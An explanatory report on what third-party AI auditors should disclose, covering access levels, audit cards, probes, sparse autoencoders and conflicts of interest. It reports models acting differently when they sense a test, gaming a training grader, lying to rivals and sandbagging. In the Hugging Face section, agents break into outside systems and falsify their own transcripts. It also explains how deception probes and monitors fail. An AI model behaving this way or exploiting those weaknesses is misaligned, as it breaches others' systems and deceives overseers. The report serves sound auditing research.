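# What third-party AI auditors should disclose about their methods

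## Third-party audits of AI models and the tools auditors use

In a third-party audit of an AI model, an outside body examines the model, or the company that developed it, and writes a report that other people rely on. These readers include insurers, investors, policymakers and businesses that want to build on the model. Few of them could repeat the examination, so they need the auditor to explain how its methods work, what they assume, what they covered and how they fail. The part of the report that explains this is called the disclosure statement.

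*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits from verification and evaluation. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. In an audit, which can involve both, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technologies and claims to assure others that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The paper sets a stricter test for audits of "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best. This test requires, among other things, deep access to non-public information. By that test, frontier auditing did not yet exist as a practice in December 2025, though the paper counts a few early examples.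 The word "audit" is commonly used more loosely, for most outside testing that ends in a report.

### Who does the auditing

Small specialist organisations do much of the auditing. METR, a non-profit, assesses what models can do on their own and how developers manage the risk; Apollo Research looks for deception; SecureBio tests for dangerous knowledge of biology. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release, and developers have fixed safety problems that these bodies found. Commercial assurance firms have entered the field from cybersecurity. One is Schellman, whose chief executive wrote *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an article about the White House's agreement with AI companies. The article includes a note that Schellman sells the kind of service it discusses.

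Third-party auditors usually have to work quickly. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR spent two weeks on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and that SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

Developers test their own models far more heavily than outside auditors do. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 4.8, with contributions from a few outside testers. A developer's staff know the model best and can inspect any part of it. But they work for a company that gains from an early release, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of a test or to sign off in time for a launch. An outside auditor has no product to launch but usually has less access, and the developer can influence when the testing happens, what it includes and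 how much of it the public reads.

### Black-box and white-box access

Black-box access lets an auditor send queries to a model and study the answers, much as the public does through a chat window. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves, and the internal states it computes while processing text. Anyone can have white-box access to a model whose developer publishes the weights, but for the closed models of most leading companies, the developer decides who gets it.

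Intermediate arrangements are called grey-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) added the term "outside-the-box access" for material around the model, such as training data, source code and the results of internal tests.

Casper and colleagues wrote their paper earlier in the debate, when people still disputed whether auditors could rely on queries and answers alone. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google had told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues called that claim unsubstantiated. They argued that a language model accepts so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and so miss rare failures. A developer who knows the test questions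 can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

A black-box auditor also cannot examine a product's components separately. The think tank RUSI (2026) distinguishes a model from a system, which is the model plus its interface, data pipelines and safety filters. If a system refuses a dangerous request, the refusal alone does not show whether it came from the model or a filter. With white-box access, an auditor can run stronger automated attacks, retrain the model slightly to bring out dormant abilities, and inspect its internal states. Casper and colleagues also concluded that nobody can properly interpret an audit's results without knowing what access the auditor had and what methods they used.

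By 2026, the case for deeper access relied on a newer problem, evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use and behave differently during the test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports results from a joint project with OpenAI. When the researchers deleted passages about being in a test from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor who can only send queries cannot run that experiment, because it requires editing the model's reasoning partway through. Reading a model's written reasoning also doesn't reveal every case of evaluation awareness. Anthropic's analysis of the internal states of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%,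 compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words.

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators still had only black-box access. Developers worry that deeper access would expose their trade secrets. To address this, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes special hardware that would let auditors analyse a model's internal computations without seeing the raw weights.

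### Activations, layers and positions

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which revises the list using the tokens that came before. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Qwen3-8B, a small open model that researchers often use, has 36 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers. A sentence of twenty tokens therefore produces 720 activations, or nearly three million unlabeled numbers.

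The position at which an auditor reads a model's activations matters because the model may plan words before writing them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". A tool that describes activations in words mentioned a rabbit in its description of the activation at the line break, when the model had not yet written any of the second line. To check this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with a few related words, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When they scaled the difference up enough, the model dropped the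 rabbit and most often ended on "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd, so the line break may hold only part of the plan.

### Four tools that work on activations

A latent-space tool is any method for drawing conclusions from a model's activations instead of its answers. Auditors have four main kinds, which differ most in what they output.

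A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property, such as lying. It gives each activation a score for that property. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic made a very simple probe for evaluation awareness. Researchers recorded the activation at the end of a prompt about an AI "undergoing testing", did the same for a matching prompt about an ordinary conversation, and subtracted one from the other. The result is a direction, and activations that lie further along it score higher.

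A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that takes in an activation and rewrites it as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, each with its own strength. The features are unlabeled, so a person or another model has to infer what each one stands for from the texts that activate it most. In Anthropic's tests, a feature labeled "missing attachment" was active while Opus 4.8 described an image that nobody had supplied.

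An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It takes an activation and a question in plain language, and answers in plain language. Researchers have to train it on questions whose answers they already know, for example from the text that produced the activation.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models that describes activations without needing a question from the auditor. The first model turns an activation into a short description in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. The reward doesn't require the description to be true, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions can contain plainly false details, such as a named king who appears nowhere in the text.

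### The reading of Claude Opus 4.8

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that NLAs are already commonly used to examine models before release. Their example is Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. In part of its training, the model attempted tasks and a grader scored its attempts. Anthropic wanted to know how often the model's processing concerned the grader when neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned one.

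Researchers sampled tens of thousands of training episodes. In each episode, they took a middle layer's activations at fifty random tokens from the model's own turns and used an NLA to describe each activation in words. A second program, itself built on a Claude model, then judged whether each description reflected reasoning about a grader. It found such reasoning in around 5% of episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's written output mentioned the subject. A further check for signs that the model was gaming the grader flagged 0.5% of all episodes, though some of these were probably harmless.

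Anthropic warned that the 5% could be too low, since fifty tokens are a small fraction of an episode, and that it is an average over training that may not describe the finished model. The company had some evidence from other early experiments that the NLA was not simply inventing the grader, but did not trust the method to give precise rates. Because Anthropic was testing its own model, this was not a third-party audit. An outside auditor who used the same tool should give readers the same kind of warning, but would have less opportunity to run the follow-up experiments behind it.

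### Inductive bias, coverage and failure modes

Such warnings belong to categories that also apply to much simpler instruments, such as a hand-held metal detector. A guard who relies on one to find weapons assumes that weapons contain metal, and will miss a plastic knife however carefully they search. This kind of assumption is called a method's inductive bias. It is built into the method before the method is applied to any data, and it determines what the method can find.

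Coverage is the share of a model's layers, positions, inputs and behaviours that the auditor examined. If a guard checks coats with a metal detector but skips shoes, a steel knife in a shoe will get through even though the detector could have found it. A failure mode is a known way in which a method gives a wrong or misleading result. For example, belt buckles set off a metal detector, and a weak battery can leave it silent over a real weapon.

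In the Opus 4.8 study, the fifty tokens per episode are a limit on coverage, and the false details in NLA descriptions are a failure mode. The method's inductive bias is harder to spot. It includes the assumption that whatever matters will show up at the layer the method reads. Bazzani and Mossing found reason to question that assumption when they applied an NLA trained on layer 24 to versions of Qwen3-8B that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. For six of the words, the NLA revealed the secret more reliably from an activation at an early layer than from one at layer 24. An auditor who read only layer 24 and reported no sign of a secret would have been accurate but could easily have misled readers.

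### The position in December 2026

Readers will soon have many more audit reports to judge. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

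Krywko wrote in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, in September 2026, that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of a frontier model involves, and that people in the field disagree even about the basics. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around thirty AI companies, objected that evaluators who share an office and a social life with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Chiodo also thinks documents alone are of little use to auditors, who need above all to talk to people.

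Published accounts of outside testing have so far given little detail. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' reports on new models often leave out details of the outside testers' methods, and sometimes the testers' names. METR ran a pilot of third-party risk assessment in early 2026. It stood by its conclusions, but its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls for clearer standards than the pilot achieved on what developers should disclose to the assessor and what the public should learn.

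## Stating the question, the access and the auditor's interests

A disclosure statement should begin with the exact claim the auditor tested. "The model is honest" is too broad to test in a week or two. An auditor can test something narrower, such as whether one version of a model, with its safety filters off, denies knowing answers that it gives in other settings. If the report mentions only honesty, readers will assume the auditor tested far more than this narrow claim.

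A well-conducted audit can also be of little use if it addresses the wrong question. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, an article from CDT, a US digital-rights group, points to a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to be too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

Readers also need to know what kind of work the auditor did. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists independent evaluations of risks such as biosecurity separately from methodology reviews, in which outsiders assess how OpenAI runs its own evaluations. "Independently assessed" would describe either kind of work, even though an auditor who only reviewed the methodology has not tested the model.

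The statement should then name the model version and the safeguards in place. Refusals and filters can hide what a model can do, so evaluators sometimes ask for a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse requests. Testing that version shows roughly what an attacker could get if every safeguard failed, while testing the released product shows what an ordinary user could get at the time of the test. The results can differ widely, so readers need to know which version was tested to make use of them.

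### Audit cards

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a template for this kind of information, which they drew from 25 earlier papers and refined in interviews with experts. The template has three principles, which apply throughout a report, and six features, which are specific things to describe. The team then scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between October 2023 and February 2025, giving each component 2 for full reporting, 1 for minimal reporting and 0 for none.

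| Component | What the auditor should state | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Principle: justification | Why these methods and measures suit the question | 1.10 |
| Principle: assumptions | What must be true for the test to bear on real use | 0.56 |
| Principle: limitations | What the evidence cannot support | 1.30 |
| Feature: who | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Feature: what | The version and parts tested, the risk in question, and what would make the result out of date | 1.25 |
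| Feature: how | The set-up, and how to read the scores | 1.15 |
| Feature: access and resources | The level of access, documents, time, computing power and funding | 0.35 |
| Feature: integrity | How the auditors were chosen and paid, conflicts of interest, and contract terms | 0.15 |
| Feature: review | Who checked the work, and how to send corrections | 1.10 |

The scores measure how fully a report covers each component, not how good the testing was. A report would get a 2 for review if it stated that it had no outside review and explained why.

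Reports did much better at disclosing limitations than assumptions, probably because limitations are easier to write. Any auditor can say that testing was incomplete, but to state an assumption, they have to work out what the method depends on. Staufer and colleagues found that most reports discussed limitations in general terms, without linking them to particular choices of method.

Only seven of the 20 reports gave any information on access and resources, and none gave enough to score a 2. Only three gave any on integrity. All three were developers' own papers, and they mostly described the arrangements for people hired as a human comparison group. Seven of the 20 reports came from outside bodies, and none of these scored any points for explaining how the auditors were chosen or paid. No report stated what would make its findings out of date.

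The sample is small and the scale is coarse. The integrity average looks worse than it is, because 13 of the reports came from developers, and readers already know that a developer pays its own staff. Auditors also had little prompting to do better. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight called for reporting on integrity and two on access and resources.

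### What has changed since the survey

By January 2026, some outside evaluators were getting more time and could read models' written reasoning, but evaluators still typically had days, not weeks, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

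The vocabulary for describing access has also improved. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not say what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues suggest splitting access into access to the model, information about the model, and time. They also define three levels, which are AL1 (black-box access with minimal information), AL2 (grey-box access with substantial information) and AL3 (white-box access with comprehensive information). These are separate from the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, which grade the audit as a whole. A level is a useful summary, but an auditor should still describe each part of the access, because some combinations, such as four days of access to every activation with no documents, don't fit any of the three levels.

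Developers have also begun to describe their terms for outside evaluators. In a survey answer in Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), one company says that it gives evaluators a higher query limit than the public and neither logs nor keeps what they type. Evaluators may publish "after company review or possible redaction". Each of these terms affects what a reader can conclude. A query limit, for example, makes it harder to catch a behaviour that appears once in 50,000 conversations.

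### How much access, data and computing power matter

Knowing that an auditor had only black-box access, or only a hundred queries, doesn't tell a reader how much the limit mattered. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this for three audit tasks. For each task they trained probes to do the auditor's job, and varied three resources:

- Access started with the model's output alone. The researchers then added the numerical scores behind the output, and then the hidden layers (the layers between input and output) one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.
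- Data was the number of queries or transcripts.
- Computing power was the size of the probe, counted in adjustable parameters.

They ran every combination 64 times with different random seeds.

In the fairness task, the auditor estimates the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers whose gaps varied widely and allowed 4 to 100 queries per estimate. A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With the larger probes, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

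In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer answers some queries with the model's response to a different input, and the auditor must detect the swaps. Goyal and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random manipulated response above a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however much data it had. The numerical score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

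The lie-detection task used four open language models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The researchers used a system prompt (background instructions that come before the user's question) to tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply, but not the system prompt. Adding access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probe scored 0.90. With one hidden layer, it scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

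Access helped little on the fairness task because a fairness gap is a property of the model's outputs. Suppose a model approves 60% of applicants in one group and 50% in another, a true gap of 0.10. If an auditor estimates the gap from 50 queries for each group, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/50 + 0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 0.10, which is as large as the gap itself. Sending 5,000 queries for each group reduces the standard error to about 0.01, while looking at activations doesn't reduce it.

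The same false sentence could be a mistake or a lie, depending on what information the model had and what goal it was pursuing, and the activations carry traces of both. One layer was nearly enough to detect lies, plausibly because each layer passes on much of what it receives, so the last layer holds most of what the probe needs. This was not true of manipulation, where the auditor needs to know what the input was and the layers near the output may have lost that information.

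The gain in lie detection may also be partly an illusion. Goyal and colleagues note that the activations may reflect the system prompt's instruction to lie, in which case the probe has partly learned to detect the instruction. When they tested the probes on kinds of lies that were not in the training data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Probes for two of the models were close to chance on one of these kinds, in which a model under pressure chooses a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. More training data generally made the results on new kinds of lies slightly worse.

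The benefit of access also varied between models. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text alone. The fairness and manipulation results come from tiny networks with five inputs, so the exact figures won't carry over to a frontier model.

An auditor who uses a lie-detecting probe should state which layers the probe reads, how many transcripts it was trained on, what kinds of lies those transcripts contained, and how it performed on other kinds. An auditor who estimates a fairness gap should state the number of queries first, and need not present black-box access as a weakness.

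### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Their account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms of their work in unusual detail.

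The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, how they worked together, and whether the nature of the test contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement left out whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were adequate. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, although it has said publicly that related behaviour began in May and that agents kept compromising its systems after 13 July. The researchers could establish what happened in those weeks but not how dangerous the agents are in general.

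The researchers began with about 80 transcripts of agents' activity that OpenAI had selected, and soon had about 285. To find out how much was missing, they took a random sample of the agents' messages to one another. Fifteen of these concerned the attack, and the researchers could find the sender of only three in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and found the sender in those transcripts for roughly 30% of the messages. It then used a simple search to select about 1,200 transcripts for the researchers, who already had some of them. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them. They learned only at this stage that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, which a report published after their second visit would have missed.

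The outside researchers could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The outside researchers also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure, but they could request datasets, and they interviewed nine staff members.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The transcripts were too long for the three researchers to read, so they used this access to have an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the analysis. Some of the agents in the breach ran on the same model. METR noticed no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but says it cannot rule this out.

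OpenAI agreed from the start that the researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but it could remove any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted over a hundred passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to quote only thirty in the public report, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. The front page states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

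A commenter on the LessWrong forum, where *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* also appeared, criticised OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The objection is fair, but readers can make it only because METR published the terms.

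### Who chose the auditor, who paid and who could edit

Most conflicts of interest in AI auditing begin with the choice of auditor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that developers may bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. This is sensible, but it leaves the developer to judge what is useful. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing, and that it promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed incidents at OpenAI. Auditors should therefore disclose in their reports how the developer chose them and, if they know, whether it turned others down.

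An auditor's financial ties to the developer are the more familiar problem. Several US states have passed or considered schemes in which private bodies would certify AI companies. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay their own certifiers, which rewards leniency, and proposes mandatory insurance instead. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds that many assessors are small, so they may depend heavily on one developer's fees. A fee's share of the auditor's income is therefore more informative than its dollar amount. The checklist from Staufer and colleagues also includes earlier payments from the same company, financial interests in the system, non-disclosure agreements, and any pay that depends on performance.

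An auditor that depends on a developer's goodwill should say so, even if it receives no payment. METR, whose work relies on good relationships with AI companies, did this. Its researchers wrote that they were aware during the inquiry that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Redwood Research is less dependent on such relationships. In a comment under *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment*, one of its members wrote that losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" but would not threaten its existence.

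Finally, the auditor should say who saw drafts, what they could remove, and what changed as a result. Some removals are legitimate, since a report can expose trade secrets or help attackers. METR's front-page statement is a good model, but it covers only removals that the auditor considered important, and readers can't check that judgement. Listing each removal by place and type, such as "one figure, computing power, section 3", would help readers assess that judgement without revealing the secret.

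## Stating what probes and sparse autoencoders assume

Readers also need to know what the auditor's tools can detect. A probe is trained to detect one property that researchers chose in advance, so the main danger is that it has learned to detect something else that usually occurs with that property. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces its own list of features, which depends on choices its developers made before training.

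### The arithmetic of a probe

Most probes are linear, which means that they compute a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the numbers in the activation. Training sets the weights, w₁ to wₙ, and the constant b so that examples with the property score high and examples without it score low. A standard formula then converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, and the probe flags the text if that number is above a threshold. Suppose an activation has only three numbers, (2, −1, 3), the weights are (0.5, 1, 0.2) and b is 0. The score is 1 − 1 + 0.6 = 0.6, which converts to about 0.65. The probe flags the text at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

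Whoever builds a probe chooses its threshold and where it reads activations. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used the activation from the model's middle layer at the last token of a reply, and tried thresholds that caught between 60% and 99% of known lies.

A linear probe assumes that the property it detects lies along one direction in the space of activations. This assumption can fail even for a simple lie. Suppose a model reports whether a light is on, and its activations record only whether the light is on and whether the model is about to say "on". The model lies when these two facts disagree. A linear probe scores each reply with a weighted sum of the two facts. Under any weights, the scores of the two possible lies have the same total as the scores of the two honest replies, so the two lies can't both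 score above both honest replies. The probe will work here only if the activations also record whether the two facts disagree.

Detecting different kinds of deception may also require different directions. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that earlier work found that a model can represent different types of deception differently, although some types overlap heavily.

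A probe also assumes that its training examples resemble the cases in the audit. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained lie detectors on scenarios in which an AI system holds sensitive information and a user asks about it. Their detector for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.98, but a prompt had instructed the model to deceive in all but 122 of the 2,928 test lies. For those 122, the chance that the detector scored the lie above the truthful reply to the same question was 0.72 or 0.53, depending on the training data. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged 2% of them.

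Hollinsworth and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. Some of them stated the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful reply did. Still, a reader who saw only the 0.98 would expect the detector to catch far more of the lies that a model tells unprompted than it did, and those are the lies an auditor most wants to find.

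### When a probe detects the instruction

A probe's label may not describe what the probe has learned. One common way to train a deception probe is to take true statements, such as "Water contains hydrogen", and put each one after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be dishonest. Researchers label the model's activations "honest" in the first case and "deceptive" in the second. Because only the instruction differs, a probe that had merely learned to recognise the word "dishonest" would get every training example right.

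Such probes can still do well on more realistic tests. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes one that scored above 0.96 on scenarios such as insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Later work found that these probes also respond to spurious cues.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested probes from earlier work on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Their copy of the instruction-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.862 on Llama 3.3 70B when the true replies came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from a character. In that test, the prompt alone reveals which replies are false. When the researchers placed both kinds of reply after the same character prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438, which is worse than chance.

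They also asked the model simple questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told it to answer in square brackets. They compared the activations for "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with those for "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answers as more truthful. These probes were apparently tracking, at least in part, whether the answer followed the instruction.

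Better training data can fix much of this. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe partly on questions with prompts instructing the model to answer wrongly, and labelled each answer by whether it was factually correct. The new probe scored 1.000 on the bracket test, which is unsurprising because they had designed the training data to remove that cue. Its score of 0.976 with the shared character prompt is stronger evidence. But other misleading cues probably remain. On another model, one of the earlier probes scored almost perfectly on the bracket test and two similar tests, but only 0.171 with the shared character prompt.

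### When a probe's result comes out backwards

A mislabeled probe can also lead an auditor to conclude the opposite of what is true. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, set up a game in which the prompt gives the value of a flag, 0 or 1, and someone asks the model for it. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite value.

| Who asks | True value | Answer the game calls for |
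|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

In the ally rows, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained to detect one gets the same training data as a probe trained to detect the other. Nobody can tell from that data which one the probe has learned. In the rival rows, the two values are always opposite, so a probe that has learned the expected answer will rank the true values in reverse.

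Jayabahu used rewards to train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on the game until it lied to rivals every time. At the model's final layer, a probe trained only on activations from when allies asked had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value when a rival asked. A probe trained on activations from both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same test activations. An auditor who used only the first probe could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

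The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from including rivals. The prompt also stated the flag's value, so the probe may have read a copy of it. The fix also needs labelled examples of deception, and an auditor may have none for a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

Jayabahu also tested whether retraining the probe for each condition affects the results. Across 14 variants of a prompt, a single fixed probe had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000 when a rival asked, while retrained probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000. The retrained probes' results alone would make it look as if the prompts had changed how the model represents the truth. For one prompt, both probes were perfectly accurate when an ally asked, but when a rival asked, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. Perfect accuracy on held-out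 examples of the same kind is therefore not enough to establish what a probe detects.

Honest text can also set off a deception probe. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, built tests containing only honest examples, and two published deception probes raised false alarms on them. They warn that probes may respond to high-stakes vocabulary, villainous characters or role-play. An auditor can check for this with little effort by running the probe on honest text that contains these features.

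### The arithmetic of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE approximates each activation as a sum of feature directions:

reconstruction = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is the direction of one feature, each z is that feature's strength, and b is a constant list of numbers. The strengths are never negative, and most of them are zero. In the standard version, training adjusts the SAE to make this quantity small:

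loss = ‖activation − reconstruction‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second part is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and is weighted by λ. Some newer SAEs, called TopK SAEs, drop the penalty and instead allow a fixed number of active features, often 64.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4), b is zero, and the SAE's dictionary (its full set of features) has one feature pointing along each axis. The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly by using these features at strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. If the dictionary also has a feature pointing along (0.6, 0.8), the SAE can rebuild the activation exactly with that feature alone at strength 5. The penalty is then 5λ, so training favours using the single feature. An auditor would report two concepts with the first dictionary and one with the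 second, although the activation is the same.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) assumes that the model stores concepts as directions, and that each activation combines only a few of them. It doesn't test either assumption. In practice, an SAE also has many more features than the activation has numbers, so the same activation can be broken down into features in many ways. A typical SAE for Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 features for activations of 2,304 numbers.

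### Dictionary size, training text and random seed

A larger dictionary may split one concept across several features, and the split may not be meaningful. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features that respond to arbitrary subsets of mathematical terms. It also describes a known problem in which a feature seems to track a concept but stays inactive in some cases because a different feature responds to them. An inactive "deception" feature is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't deceiving anyone.

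An SAE has little chance to learn a concept that rarely appears in its training text. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) argue in *Retrieval is Enough* that such concepts are effectively lost until someone retrains the SAE. They did not test this by retraining one, but their own tool, which searches a stored collection of activations, did badly on summaries of US legislation until they added some legal documents to the collection. An auditor who applies an SAE trained on general web text to an agent's work logs should expect similar gaps.

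The random seed, which sets the initial weights, changes which features an SAE learns even when every other setting is the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, a small older model, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had one pointing in nearly the same direction. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many features appeared in nearly every SAE, while a smaller group appeared in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction much more than removing four times as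 many unstable ones. The unstable features more often responded to surface details such as fragments of words.

Seed dependence is therefore a reason to check particular features, but it doesn't justify rejecting the whole method. An auditor whose finding rests on one feature can train a few more SAEs with different random seeds and report how many of them contain it.

### The unexplained part of the activation

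An SAE never rebuilds activations perfectly, and whatever it misses is invisible to an auditor who looks only at features. The usual measure of fit is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction. However, this measure can be badly misleading when a few numbers in the activations are extremely large, as happens in many language models, because nearly all the variance can then lie along one direction. If that direction holds 99% of the variance, an SAE that reconstructs it perfectly but misses a third of the remaining variance still has an explained variance of about 0.997.

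Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a more extreme case. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but failed to explain 33% of the variance outside the main direction. If an auditor reported only the first figure, readers would not know how much of the remaining variance was unexplained.

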